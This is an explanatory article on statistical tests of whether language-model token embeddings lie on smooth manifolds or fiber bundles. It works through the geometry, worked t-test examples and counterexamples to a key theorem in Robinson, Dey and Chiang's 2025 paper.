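# Statistical tests of manifold and fiber-bundle structure in language model token embeddings

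## Tokens as points in space, and what a manifold or fiber bundle would be

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of text fragments, called tokens, and stores each one as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Statistical tests of manifold and fiber-bundle structure check, one token at a time, whether the surrounding points look like a sample from a smooth shape. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) applies such tests to four open models, GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and reports that each has tokens whose surroundings do not fit a smooth shape. This result matters for the many methods of studying language models that assume smoothness. The paper also concludes from it that certain tokens make a model's answers unstable.

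### Tokens and their embeddings

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 50,257 tokens, including the word "playground" and the fragment "uddled". The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one list of numbers per token. That list is the token's embedding, and its length, the latent dimension ℓ, is 768 in GPT-2 and 4096 in the three larger models. The developers choose the list of tokens before training begins, and training then sets the numbers in the table.

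The lookup ignores context. "Monitor" gets the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb, and only later layers can distinguish the two uses. The tests apply only to the embedding table.

The 768 numbers for each GPT-2 token are the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two tokens is the ordinary Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates). Most of the space is far from any token. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, observed that the points look like samples from a larger continuous shape that fills the gaps between them. This shape, the token subspace T, is an idealisation, because the model contains only 50,257 points. A claim about the smoothness of T is therefore a claim about what sort of shape could plausibly have produced those points.

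### Manifolds, boundaries and singularities

A manifold is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that can be bent and stretched, without tearing or gluing, into a piece of ordinary Euclidean space of a fixed dimension. The surface of a sphere, for example, is a manifold of dimension two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space, because a small patch around any point flattens into a piece of the plane. The dimension must be the same at every point (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016, *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*). A sphere together with a separate loop of wire is not a manifold, because the sphere has dimension two and the loop has dimension one, though each is a manifold on its own.

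A flat disc does not satisfy the rule at its rim, where one can move inwards or along the rim but not outwards. The disc is a manifold with boundary, which means that near the rim it resembles half of a Euclidean space with a flat edge.

Neither description works at a singularity. One example is the point where a straight line is attached to a sphere. Removing that point splits its neighbourhood into two pieces, a disc with a hole in it and a short length of line. Removing a point from a patch of the plane leaves a single piece, and removing one from a line leaves two pieces of line, so no choice of dimension fits the junction. A cusp, such as the tip of a thorn, can be flattened by bending and stretching, so it meets the definition above. But it isn't smooth, because it never looks flat however far one magnifies it. The tests concern smooth manifolds, so a cusp also counts as a singularity.

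### Fiber bundles

A ribbon a hundred metres long and a centimetre wide looks like a two-dimensional surface within a circle of a few millimetres, but is practically a line within a circle of several metres. A fiber bundle describes both scales together. The long direction forms the base space, S, and the short segments across the ribbon are the fibers.

Formally, the bundle is a map p from T onto the base S whose Jacobian matrix (the table of its partial derivatives) has rank equal to the dimension of S at every point. This condition makes T locally a product of a piece of the base and a fiber, whose dimension is the dimension of T minus that of S. Mathematicians usually call such a map a fibered manifold, which Robinson and colleagues shorten to fiber bundle. They suggest treating the base as signal and the fibers as noise, with the same number of noise dimensions everywhere. A ribbon that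 becomes a single thread partway along is not a fiber bundle, because its fibers are line segments in the ribbon part and single points in the thread part.

The ribbon is also a two-dimensional manifold with boundary. More generally, the theorem behind the tests assumes that T is a manifold with boundary, and any manifold with boundary is a fiber bundle over itself, with single points as fibers. The bundle hypothesis therefore allows no shapes beyond manifolds with boundary. It does allow the apparent dimension to drop as one looks at a wider area, from two to one for the ribbon. The manifold hypothesis being tested, which is about manifolds without boundary, does not allow this drop.

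### Reach

The reach of a shape, written τ, is the largest distance within which every outside point has a unique nearest point on the shape. A sphere of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point on the surface. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains that a ball can roll freely around a shape if the ball's radius is smaller than the reach. The paper proves that when the reach is small, the shape bends sharply somewhere, or two parts of it come close to touching, like the ends of a horseshoe, or both.

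A flat ribbon has infinite reach, however narrow it is, because every convex shape does. Rolling it lengthwise into a tube reduces its reach to the tube's radius.

The reach is zero where the line meets the sphere, because there are points in the angle between them, arbitrarily close to the junction, that are equally far from both. Replacing the line with a very thin tube that flares out smoothly where it meets the sphere gives a smooth surface with no singularities but a tiny reach. If the tube is thin enough, a given number of sample points will not be enough to distinguish the two shapes. The finding is therefore that, near certain tokens, the token subspace either breaks the assumed structure or is very sharply curved.

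### The manifold hypothesis and its uses

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that high-dimensional data lie close to a manifold of much lower dimension. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, attribute the low dimension to constraints from physical laws. For example, photographs of one object under changing light and camera angles vary with only a few quantities, however many pixels they have. No comparable argument applies to token embeddings. Training can put them anywhere, and Robinson and colleagues see no prior reason to expect a manifold.

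Statisticians like the manifold assumption because it makes hard estimation problems tractable. One example is estimating how densely data points cluster around a given location. Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019), in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold*, showed that when the data lie on a smooth enough manifold of dimension d, the error shrinks with the number of points n like n^(−β/(2β+d)), where β measures the smoothness of the density. Without a manifold, the full dimension of the space replaces d. If β = 2 and constants are ignored, GPT-2's 50,257 points reduce the error to about 97 per cent of its value at n = 1 in 768 dimensions, and to about 21 per cent on a ten-dimensional manifold.

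Much practical software assumes that data lie on a manifold. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, fits a manifold to any points it is given, without warning when they came from something else. Most manifold-learning methods also need the dimension as an input, as Kim and colleagues point out. Researchers often estimate a single dimension for a whole dataset, which can be misleading for a vocabulary. Robinson, Dey and Sweet estimated the dimension around each GPT-2 token separately and got a median of about 16 for tokens containing a digit and 498 for the rest. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found a range of dimensions, and the tokens with low dimensions were often in clusters of related meaning.

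Papers from 2026 differ on whether to assume that all token embeddings lie on one smooth manifold. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still adopts this as a hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites the 2025 tests and assumes only a local version, in which small neighbourhoods lie near a manifold or a small union of manifolds. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) still uses UMAP before clustering but does not treat UMAP's output as evidence of global geometry.

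### What a finite set of points can show

Taken literally, the hypothesis is true of every vocabulary, because infinitely many manifolds pass through any finite set of points. Berenfeld and Hoffmann illustrate this with two smooth curves through the same dots, one bending gently and the other winding tightly back and forth. A single curve can pass through all 50,257 GPT-2 embeddings if it twists enough. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a lower bound on the reach, which rules out the tightly wound curve. It also requires treating the points as a sample from the manifold, so that gaps and crowding among them provide information about it. This is a substantive assumption, because a vocabulary is a complete list that nobody drew at random.

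Fefferman and colleagues built a test that considers only manifolds with a fixed dimension d, a maximum volume V and a minimum reach τ. From random samples, their algorithm reports either that a manifold within somewhat looser limits passes close to the data, or that no manifold within somewhat stricter limits does. At least one of these is always true, and the algorithm reports a true one with a probability the user sets in advance. How much looser or stricter the limits are depends on a constant C whose value the paper does not specify, and Robinson and colleagues give this as the reason nobody can run the test in practice. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) also searches a class with fixed limits, on dimension, degree and a condition number.

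### The statistical vocabulary

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. Here, the null is that the token subspace near a given token is regular, with a reach above some stated value. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. The analyst chooses a significance level beforehand and rejects the null when the p-value falls below it. Robinson and colleagues use 0.001, so a correctly calibrated test would wrongly reject the null for one in a thousand regular tokens.

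But GPT-2 has fifty thousand tokens, and each gets its own test. Even if they all sat on a perfectly regular shape, testing at a level of 0.001 would produce about 50 rejections by chance. Statisticians therefore correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by that number, so for GPT-2 a rejection requires a p-value below about 0.00000002. This keeps the chance of even one false rejection under 0.001 but misses many real irregularities. Milder corrections allow a small share of the rejections to be false.

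Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that it is true. A two-headed coin tossed three times lands heads every time, but a fair coin does so one time in eight, so the result isn't enough to reject fairness even though the coin is not fair. Similarly, a token may pass a test because its surroundings are regular or because too few points lie nearby to reveal an irregularity. Robinson and colleagues call a failure to reject "uninformative" in their abstract. A rejection counts against the null as a whole and does not identify which part failed. The cause could be a singularity, a reach smaller than the one assumed, or points spread unevenly over a smooth shape. A "flagged token" is therefore one where a test rejects, whatever the cause, and a "singular token" is one that is actually at a singularity.

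### The authors and their claim about outputs

Michael Robinson is a mathematician at American University, Sourya Dey works at the research company Galois, and Tony Chiang is at the University of Washington. The US defence research agency DARPA partly funded their work, which grew out of the 2024 study. That study estimated dimensions but had no formal hypothesis test. The 2025 paper has two versions. The earlier one has three tests and lists every flagged token. The revised one, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, presents the procedure as an algorithm and applies it to synthetic shapes. The definitions here follow the earlier version.

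Both versions use a theorem about how many points should lie within a given distance of a token to estimate dimension from neighbour counts. The null hypothesis of the manifold test is that the estimate stays constant as the distance grows. The fiber bundle test has a weaker null hypothesis, that the estimate never increases. In the earlier version, the manifold test flagged between 33 and 68 tokens per model, and the fiber bundle tests flagged far fewer.

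Because of these rejections, Robinson and colleagues expect that if two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains a flagged token, the response to that one will be less stable. In their conference poster, they also suggest that singularities may explain "glitch tokens", which trigger erratic output. But the tests measure only distances between embeddings, and in the earlier text they leave it to future experiments to measure how much flagged tokens change the variability of responses.

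## How the number of neighbours within a radius reveals dimension

The tests estimate dimension by counting neighbours. If tokens lie along a line, a ball of twice the radius around one of them holds twice as many tokens. On a flat sheet it holds four times as many, and in a solid block eight times. In general, a ball of radius r in d-dimensional Euclidean space has the volume

v = K r^d, where K = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1).

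Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. K is 2 on a line, π in the plane and 4π/3 in three-dimensional space. Taking logarithms gives log v = log K + d log r, so the plot of log v against log r is a straight line with slope d. K only moves the line up or down.

The volume of a token subspace can't be measured directly, so Robinson and colleagues, in their 2024 study, estimated it by counting tokens. They sorted the distances from one token to all the others and took the volume within the k-th distance to be M × k, where M is the unknown volume that each token represents. Like K, M doesn't affect the slope, provided the tokens are spread evenly over the shape. Counts of the nearest few neighbours are erratic, so they started their curves at ten tokens.

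When the curve is not straight, its slope varies with the radius. The local slope at radius r is r v′(r) / v(r), where v′(r) is the rate at which the volume grows with the radius. In their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues found a slope of about 53 around the GPT-2 token "#". At that slope, increasing the radius by 9 per cent raises the number of neighbours from 10 to 1,000. The 2024 study reported a median slope of 498 for GPT-2 tokens without digits, and at that slope the same rise requires an increase of less than 1 per cent. Any change of slope must therefore occur within a narrow range of distances. For the token "$", the 2025 paper reports two changes, at radii of 3.8 and 4.0.

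### The effect of curvature

On a curved shape the power law is exact only in the limit of tiny balls. The 2025 proof relies on a 1974 paper by the geometer Alfred Gray for the correction:

v = K r^n (1 − Scal · r² / (6(n + 2)) + O(r⁴)).

Here n is the dimension of the shape, and O(r⁴) is a remainder no larger than some constant times r⁴ when r is small. Scal is the scalar curvature, which is positive where small balls hold less volume than in flat space and negative where they hold more. According to Gray and Vanhecke's *Riemannian Geometry as Determined by the Volumes of Small Geodesic Balls* (1979), Bertrand, Diguet and Puiseux derived the correction for surfaces in 1848, and Vermeil (1917) and Hotelling (1939) extended it to all dimensions. Gray's paper later added the next term.

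With the correction, the local slope is about n − Scal · r² / (3(n + 2)). A sphere of radius R in ordinary space has scalar curvature 2/R², so the slope at r = R/2 is about 1.96 instead of 2.

But Gray's balls are geodesic, meaning that distance is measured along the shape, while the tests use straight-line distance through the latent space. Karp and Pinsky derived the correction for straight-line distance in *Volume of a small Extrinsic Ball in a Submanifold* (1989), and it depends on how the shape bends within the surrounding space. The two corrections can differ in sign. On the sphere, the area within straight-line distance r is exactly πr², so the slope is 2 at every radius until the ball contains the whole sphere. On a circle of radius R, the length within distance r is 4R arcsin(r/2R), and the slope rises from 1 to 1.10 as r grows to R, which is the circle's reach.

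Some of the negative scalar curvature reported in the 2024 study could come from how the embeddings bend in the surrounding space. The study took upward-bending volume curves as a sign of negative scalar curvature and reported strongly negative values in all three of its models. But a cylinder of radius a, which has zero scalar curvature because it unrolls into a flat sheet, also has an upward-bending curve when volume is measured by straight-line distance. Putting that curve into Gray's formula gives a scalar curvature of about −3/(4a²).

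The choice of distance does not change the slope in the limit of small balls. A lemma in *Residues of manifolds* (2020) covers both distances and gives the growth rate of the volume as r^(n−1) times a smooth function. For larger balls, curvature affects the slope more as the dimension rises. On a 100-dimensional sphere, the local slope for straight-line distance is about 98.5 at a quarter of the reach and about 69 at the full reach. The manifold test's null hypothesis is a constant slope, which is a good approximation on a smooth high-dimensional shape only at radii well below the reach.

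### Theorem 1

The 2024 study counted any sharp bend in the curve, upwards or downwards, as evidence against a manifold. Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper is an attempt to work out which bends a fiber bundle can produce. In the earlier version, T is a compact manifold with boundary (it has finite extent and includes its own edges), its total volume is finite, and a map p from T onto the base S makes it a fiber bundle. A smooth embedding with reach τ places T in the latent space. Robinson and colleagues then conclude that every point ψ of the embedded shape has a radius ρ(ψ), between 0 and τ, such that the volume V(r) of the shape within distance r of ψ satisfies

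V(r) = O(r^(dim T)) for 0 ≤ r ≤ ρ(ψ),

V(r) = V(ρ(ψ)) + O((r − ρ(ψ))^(dim S)) for r ≥ ρ(ψ),

with both lines valid for small r.

They read this as a curve made of two straight pieces on the log-log plot. The first piece has slope dim T and the second has the smaller slope dim S, and the slope "must decrease through a discontinuity" where the pieces meet. The fiber bundle test depends on this reading.

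The embedded shape is a manifold of dimension dim T, so by Gray's expansion the volume of a small ball of radius r is, to a first approximation, proportional to r^(dim T). The first line of the theorem follows from taking ρ(ψ) to be the largest radius at which the ball around ψ fits entirely inside the shape.

Beyond ρ(ψ), part of the ball extends outside the shape, so the volume grows more slowly than r^(dim T). To bound the volume that remains inside, the proof replaces the part of T within the ball with a larger set made up of every whole fiber the ball touches. These fibers lie over a patch of the base whose volume grows no faster than r^(dim S), so V(r) is at most a constant times r^(dim S). The proof then turns this bound into the second line of the theorem by "recentering the asymptotic series" on ρ(ψ).

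### A strip in the plane

The 2025 paper illustrates the theorem with a long, narrow strip, a fiber bundle of the same kind as the ribbon described earlier. Let the half-width be 1 and put the token on the midline. The ball (here a disc) fits inside the strip up to r = 1, so ρ = 1, the area is πr² and the slope is 2. For larger r, the strip cuts off the disc on both sides, and the area left is

V(r) = 2√(r² − 1) + 2r² arcsin(1/r).

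The area grows at the rate 4r arcsin(1/r), the total length of the two arcs of the circle inside the strip. Multiplying this rate by r and dividing by V(r) gives a local slope of 2 at r = 1, 1.36 at r = 1.2, 1.09 at r = 2 and 1.01 at r = 5. The slope falls from dim T towards dim S, as the theorem is meant to show. Robinson and colleagues also estimated the curve from random points in a strip and described the estimate as easy and robust.

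The fibers touched by the disc fill a rectangle of length 2r and width 2, so the whole-fiber bound on the area is 4r. At r = 5 the bound is 20, and the true area is 19.87.

However, the strip does not have the predicted discontinuity. The local slope falls from 2 steeply but continuously, and is still 1.82 at r = 1.01. A test that fits two straight lines to such a curve will find a corner somewhere beyond ρ, and its location will depend on which radii the test uses.

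### The recentering step

The last step of the proof does not follow from the one before it. Suppose the volume were exactly r². Written around ρ, this is

r² = ρ² + 2ρ(r − ρ) + (r − ρ)².

The middle term is proportional to r − ρ, so just beyond ρ it is much larger than the last term. An upper limit of order r² on V(r) therefore doesn't imply that V(r) is at most V(ρ) plus a term of order (r − ρ)².

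Gray and Vanhecke obtain the volume of a ball by adding up the areas of the spheres inside it, so the volume grows at a rate equal to the area of the outermost sphere. At radius ρ, that sphere still lies inside the shape and has nonzero area, so the volume added just beyond ρ is proportional to r − ρ, whatever the dimension of the base. This agrees with the theorem when dim S is 1, as in the strip, but the theorem's second line is false when dim S is 2 or more.

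A slab of thickness 2 in three-dimensional space is a counterexample. Its base is a plane and its fibers are vertical segments, so dim T = 3 and dim S = 2. The volume of the slab within distance r of a point midway between its faces is 4πr³/3 up to r = 1 and 2πr² − 2π/3 after that. Past r = 1, the volume grows by 2π(r − 1)(r + 1), which is about 4π(r − 1) when r is close to 1, whereas the theorem requires growth of order (r − 1)².

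The slab's local slope falls as the authors expect, from 3 at r = 1 to 2.18 at r = 2 and 2.03 at r = 5, but their formula, taken literally, would give a different result. If the growth beyond ρ were proportional to (r − ρ)², it would begin at a rate of zero, so the local slope would drop to 0 at ρ and then climb towards 2. That increase is the kind that counts as a violation under the fiber bundle test.

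### Where the small-radius regime ends

The definition of ρ also causes a problem, because a ball in GPT-2's 768-dimensional latent space cannot fit inside a shape with fewer dimensions. If dim T is less than ℓ, as the manifold hypothesis proposes, then ρ is zero at every point and the first line of the theorem applies nowhere.

The fix is to consider only the part of the ball that lies in T, and to let ρ be the distance from the token to the edge of T. The slope at small radii is then dim T, as intended. *Constructive Disintegration and Conditional Modes* (2025) has propositions on this volume, the part of a curved shape inside a small ball of the surrounding space. The exponent of the radius is the dimension of the shape, and measuring distance with a different norm changes only the constant factor.

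Even after the repair, ρ is zero for a token on the edge, although according to the proof one positive radius works for all points. Around a token on the edge of the strip, the ball covers a half-disc until r = 2, so the slope is 2 up to that radius. But with ρ = 0, the second line of the theorem applies from the start and would give a slope of 1. Points near an edge are also common in high dimensions. In a ten-dimensional ball, 65 per cent of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius.

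A closed shape such as a sphere has no edge, so after the repair only the first line applies to it. The slope for a thin tube does drop from 2 to 1 as the ball grows, but only at radii larger than the tube's reach, where the theorem does not apply.

### Slopes that rise on a smooth shape

For the fiber bundle test, what matters most is whether the slope can increase on a shape that satisfies all the assumptions. It can. Consider a token at distance 1 from the straight edge of a very large flat plate with rounded corners. The plate is a compact manifold with boundary, hence a fiber bundle over itself, and its reach is infinite because it is convex. As long as the ball meets only the one edge, the plate is equivalent to a half-plane, and for r above 1 the area is

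V(r) = πr² − r² arccos(1/r) + √(r² − 1).

The dimension is 2 throughout, but the local slope falls from 2 at r = 1 to 1.64 at r = 1.5 because part of the ball now extends past the edge. The slope is lowest near r = 1.6, then rises to 1.72 at r = 3, 1.80 at r = 5 and 1.89 at r = 10. When r is much larger than the token's distance from the edge, the ball covers about half a disc, whose area also grows like r².

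This refutes the claim that slopes always decrease on a fiber bundle, but an effect this small would rarely matter in practice. A ball that crosses a single flat edge keeps at least half its volume, so the curve never falls more than log 2 below its original line. In high dimensions the local slope dips by only about 0.3, which would be hard to see in a slope of 53.

Fibers of unequal length can have a much larger effect. One example is a very narrow ribbon that widens steadily from a blunted tip, like a thin slice of cake, with a token on its midline at distance 1 from the tip. Its fibers are all line segments, which is all the definition of a bundle requires, and the shape is again convex. The slope is 2 while the ball is narrower than the ribbon, then drops to about 1. Once the ball has passed the tip, it grows only into wider parts of the ribbon, and the area inside it is proportional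 to (1 + r)². The slope is then 2r/(1 + r), which rises to 1.5 at r = 3 and 1.8 at r = 9.

The ten-dimensional version is a narrow solid cone. Its slope starts at 10, falls to about 1, then rises to 5 at r = 1 and 7.5 at r = 3. So a large, real increase in slope can occur on a smooth fiber bundle of infinite reach. A rejection by the fiber bundle test is evidence against a narrower hypothesis, in which the fibers also stay roughly the same size across the base and the base has no edge nearby. This problem affects the manifold test less because its null hypothesis excludes shapes with edges.

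### What remains of the theorem

The idea behind the theorem still works for a thin product space, where the same fiber stands over every point of a flat base. Write s for the dimension of the base, and suppose that no point on the token's own fiber is further than δ from the token. Cut the ball into slices parallel to the base. The slice at distance f along the fiber is an s-dimensional ball of radius √(r² − f²), and its local slope is s r²/(r² − f²). The slope for the whole ball is the average of these values, weighted by the volume of each slice. For any r greater than δ, it therefore lies between

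s and s r²/(r² − δ²),

as long as the ball stays clear of the base's own edges. At r = 2δ, the slope is at most a third above s, and at r = 10δ at most 1 per cent above. The strip and the slab both fit these limits. The large-radius slope of a thin product space is thus a good estimate of the dimension of its base, if the ball can grow to several times the size of the fiber.

Robinson and colleagues also caution that the second regime appears only when r and ρ are both small enough, and say that both regimes seem to occur frequently in their data. A vocabulary has too few tokens to cover a wide range of radii, which makes it hard to observe both regimes together. On a product space the local slope is never below s, the dimension of the base. With a ten-dimensional base, the radius can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2.3 between the ball that holds 10 of GPT-2's tokens and the one that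 holds all 50,257. If the smallest ball is no larger than the fiber, the slope at the largest may still be as much as 22 per cent above s. With a 50-dimensional base, the radius grows by at most 19 per cent over the same range, and the upper limit on the slope is more than three times s.

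## The test procedure and its trials on known shapes

A change in the local slope is evidence against a manifold only if it is larger than the scatter in the slopes. The 2024 study judged this by eye. The 2025 paper by Robinson and colleagues rejects the manifold hypothesis only when the change is statistically significant.

### From distances to a decision

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of tokens.
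2. Sort each token's distances in a column from smallest to largest, so that row k holds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Keep only the range of rows to be tested.
4. Estimate the local slope at smaller and larger radii within that range.
5. Test whether the slope changes by more than chance would explain.
6. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests, and reject where the result is below 0.001.

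In their 2024 study, Robinson and colleagues already used the first three steps, but they fitted one straight line through the kept rows by least squares. This gives one dimension per token and averages over any bend. Testing for bends requires separate estimates for smaller and larger radii.

### A worked example

A two-sample t-test, which compares the means of two groups of measurements, is a standard way to decide whether a slope has changed. In the version below, the two groups are adjacent windows of W slopes each, and the test runs at every position as the windows slide along the column.

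This made-up column keeps rows 10 to 18. Its points behave like a two-dimensional sample up to a radius of about 1.19 and like a four-dimensional one beyond that.

| Row k | Distance r | Local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | |
| 11 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 12 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| 13 | 1.14 | 1.96 |
| 14 | 1.19 | 2.40 |
| 15 | 1.21 | 4.04 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 3.85 |
| 17 | 1.25 | 3.68 |
| 18 | 1.27 | |

The slope at each row comes from the rows just before and after it:

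slope at row k = [log(k + 1) − log(k − 1)] / [log r(k + 1) − log r(k − 1)],

where r(k) is the distance in row k. At row 11, the count grows from 10 to 12 while the radius grows from 1.00 to 1.10. The logarithms of these two ratios are 0.182 and 0.0953, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.91. The end rows have no slope because each lacks a neighbouring row on one side.

With W = 3, the pair of windows fits in two positions. The t statistic at each position is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error:

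t = (m₂ − m₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / W),

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean slopes in the inner and outer windows, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances.

In the first position, the windows cover rows 11 to 13 and rows 14 to 16. Their mean slopes are 1.97 and 3.43, but the outer window includes the slope of 2.40 from the bend, which makes its variance large. The result is t = 2.8. The ordinary version of the test has 2W − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.048.

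Moving both windows along by one row puts the bend between them. The means are then 2.13 and 3.86, both variances are small, and t rises to 10.1, with a p-value of 0.00055. Sliding the windows therefore also locates the bend, because t is largest when the windows meet there.

A real column is much less tidy than the example. Two neighbours at almost the same distance can produce a very large slope. The t-test also assumes independent values, but adjacent slopes share some of their distances.

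With W = 3, t must exceed 8.6 for a p-value below 0.001, but with W = 20 it only has to exceed about 3.6. Longer windows can therefore detect smaller changes, including the gentle drift that curvature produces on a smooth shape. But they blur short-lived changes and cannot isolate a bend within W slopes of either end of the range.

### Correcting for many windows

A column with N rows has N − 2W − 1 window positions, each with its own p-value. Running many tests raises the chance of a false rejection, and a common remedy is Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the first hypothesis if the smallest p-value is below the significance level divided by m, the second if the next is below the level divided by m − 1, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's method gives the same protection against false rejections as Bonferroni's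 and never rejects fewer hypotheses.

In the worked example, m is 2, so at a level of 0.001 the smaller p-value must be below 0.0005 for the corrected test to reject. It is 0.00055, so the test does not reject, although a single test with the same p-value would.

The correction is stricter when it treats more p-values as one family. Suppose that each GPT-2 token has 100 window positions. If the family is the 100 tests at one token, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00001, and each regular token has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being falsely flagged. If the family includes every token in the vocabulary, the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the chance of falsely flagging any regular token in the whole model is at most one in a thousand. In the earlier text, Robinson and colleagues describe the smallest p-values in their main results table as "accounting for multiple testing", but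 do not define the family there.

### One comparison, two tests

The manifold test rejects when the slope changes significantly in either direction, while the fiber bundle test rejects only when it increases significantly. In the worked example the slope rises from 2 to 4, so both tests would have rejected if the change had remained significant after the correction. If the slope had fallen from 4 to 2 instead, only the manifold test could have rejected.

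The results in the earlier text suggest that the fiber bundle test is the manifold test with a check on direction. The text's fiber bundle table has 23 entries across the four models, and all of these tokens are also in the manifold tables. In 22 cases the fiber bundle p-value is the manifold p-value rounded up. For the GPT-2 token "Xan", for example, the manifold p-value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the fiber bundle p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁸.

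A test for increases only would normally halve the p-value whenever the slope rose. If the authors did not halve it, their fiber bundle test would wrongly reject a constant slope about half as often as its stated level allows, provided the test's other assumptions held. Not halving the p-value would also ensure that any token that fails the fiber bundle test also fails the manifold test, as it should, because every manifold is a fiber bundle.

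The earlier text has three tests because the fiber bundle test is run separately at small and large radii. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues count two, the manifold test and the fiber bundle test.

### Choosing the range of radii

The null hypothesis includes a minimum reach, so only slope changes at radii below the reach count against it. The reach of a token subspace is hard to estimate from a sample. Robinson and colleagues estimated it by looking at the volume curves of a random sample of tokens and tested only radii below that estimate.

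A range of rows only approximates a range of radii. The reach is a single distance for the whole shape, but row 1,000 may be close to a token in a crowded region and far from one in a sparse region. Using the same rows for every token may therefore keep some tests well inside the reach and take others beyond it. The p-values also don't account for the analysts having looked at some of the curves before setting the limits.

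The choice of rows can greatly change the estimated dimension. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues wrote that the right band of rows "depends delicately" on the curves, and that they moved its starting row to exclude points from regions of different dimension. Their median for Mistral 7B tokens without digits was 5.6. The 2025 medians for all Mistral tokens are 48 at small radii and 6 at large radii, so the 2024 band apparently matched the large radii. For GPT-2, the 2024 median for tokens without digits was 498, and the 2025 medians are 389 at small radii and 14 at large radii, so the 2024 band seems to have matched the small radii.

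Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, which applied the 2024 method to a transformer trained to collect coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Their "tokens" were about 4,500 images from 250 runs of the game. With neighbours at distances between 40 and 60, the estimated dimensions ranged from 6 to 45, and some images had too few neighbours for any estimate. With the volume range from 50 to 90, almost no image had an estimated dimension above 21. Under both methods, the largest cluster had estimated dimensions between 6 and 10.

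Curry and colleagues preferred the second range because the curves they inspected were straightest there. Choosing a range this way is reasonable for estimating a dimension, but it would be a poor way to set up a test for bends, because it favours the part of the curve with the fewest bends. They looked for bends separately, by eye, in the full curves of eight images, and judged that four of the curves violated the fiber bundle hypothesis. The 2025 tests improve on this in one respect, because they apply the same rule to every token once the range is fixed.

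### Three symbols in GPT-2

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the tests with the GPT-2 tokens "#", "¢" and "$". The plot on their conference poster covers radii from 3.6 to 4.0 and volumes from 10 to 1,000 tokens.

The curve for "#", with the slope of about 53 mentioned earlier, is close to a straight line, and neither test rejects.

The curve for "¢" bends at a radius of about 3.9. The authors label this a rejection of the manifold hypothesis but not of the fiber bundle hypothesis, so the slope must fall there, as it does when a ball grows wider than a narrow strip.

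For "$", the slope changes near radius 3.8 and again near 4.0. The first change counts only against a manifold, so it is a fall, and the second counts against a fiber bundle, so it is a rise. Although the two radii differ by only 5 per cent, the number of neighbours would grow fifteenfold between them at a constant slope of 53.

None of these changes is significant at the paper's 0.001 level. Robinson and colleagues say that they chose the three tokens for illustration and that the tokens' p-values are too large for inclusion in the results tables. The labels "reject manifold" and "reject fiber bundle" on the plots therefore show what a rejection would look like. All three tokens pass in the paper's main analysis.

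The 2024 study plotted curves for the same kind of symbols, including "#" and "$", and drew a stronger conclusion. Robinson and colleagues saw bends in every curve shown and called them "compelling evidence" that the token subspace is made of pieces with different dimensions. They suggested that "$" differs from other currency symbols because programming languages use it. The formal test, however, finds no bend in the curve for "#", and the bends it finds for the other two symbols are too weak to count.

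From the bend in the curve for "¢", the authors conclude that there is an irregularity roughly 3.9 units from the token, not at the token itself. The plotted curves start at ten tokens and a radius of at least 3.6, so the irregularity is further from "¢" than several of its nearest neighbours. It could lie in any direction and could also bend the curves of other tokens around it.

### Running time and code

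The complete analysis took about 12 hours per model on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-3820 processor, 32 GB of memory and no graphics card. According to Robinson and colleagues, computing the distances took nearly all of this time, and the remaining steps took a few minutes.

The distance matrix for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries, which take up 20 GB at eight bytes each. Memory use grows with the square of the vocabulary, so a model with 128,000 tokens would need about 131 GB. But the tests use only a limited range of rows, so a program could discard the other distances as it runs. Keeping the nearest 1,000 distances for each GPT-2 token would take only 0.4 GB. The authors did not need to save memory and used a standard SciPy function that stores the full matrix.

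The tests use only a model's embedding matrix, so they work on any open model. They also work on any other set of points with distances between them. Robinson and colleagues link to their code on their poster.

### The sphere

A test that depends on so many choices should be tried on shapes with known singularities. Robinson and colleagues plotted estimates from random points in a narrow strip against the exact curve, but a strip has no singularity. Calculating the slopes on a few other shapes shows what the tests can detect and what they are likely to miss.

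A sphere can serve as a control because it has no edge or singularity, so any rejection there is a false alarm. But a two-dimensional sphere is an unusually easy control, because two is the only dimension in which the slope stays constant until the ball contains the whole sphere. On a ten-dimensional sphere, the slope falls from 10 for tiny balls to 9.6 at half the reach and 8.0 at the full reach. With enough points and long windows, the manifold test would detect that fall and reject a smooth shape. A ten-dimensional sphere is therefore a better check on whether the chosen radii are small enough.

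### The cusp

The equation z⁸ = x² + y² describes a surface with a cusp. For positive z, the surface is a horn with radius z⁴ at height z, so its radius is only about 0.06 at height 0.5, and it narrows to a point at the origin.

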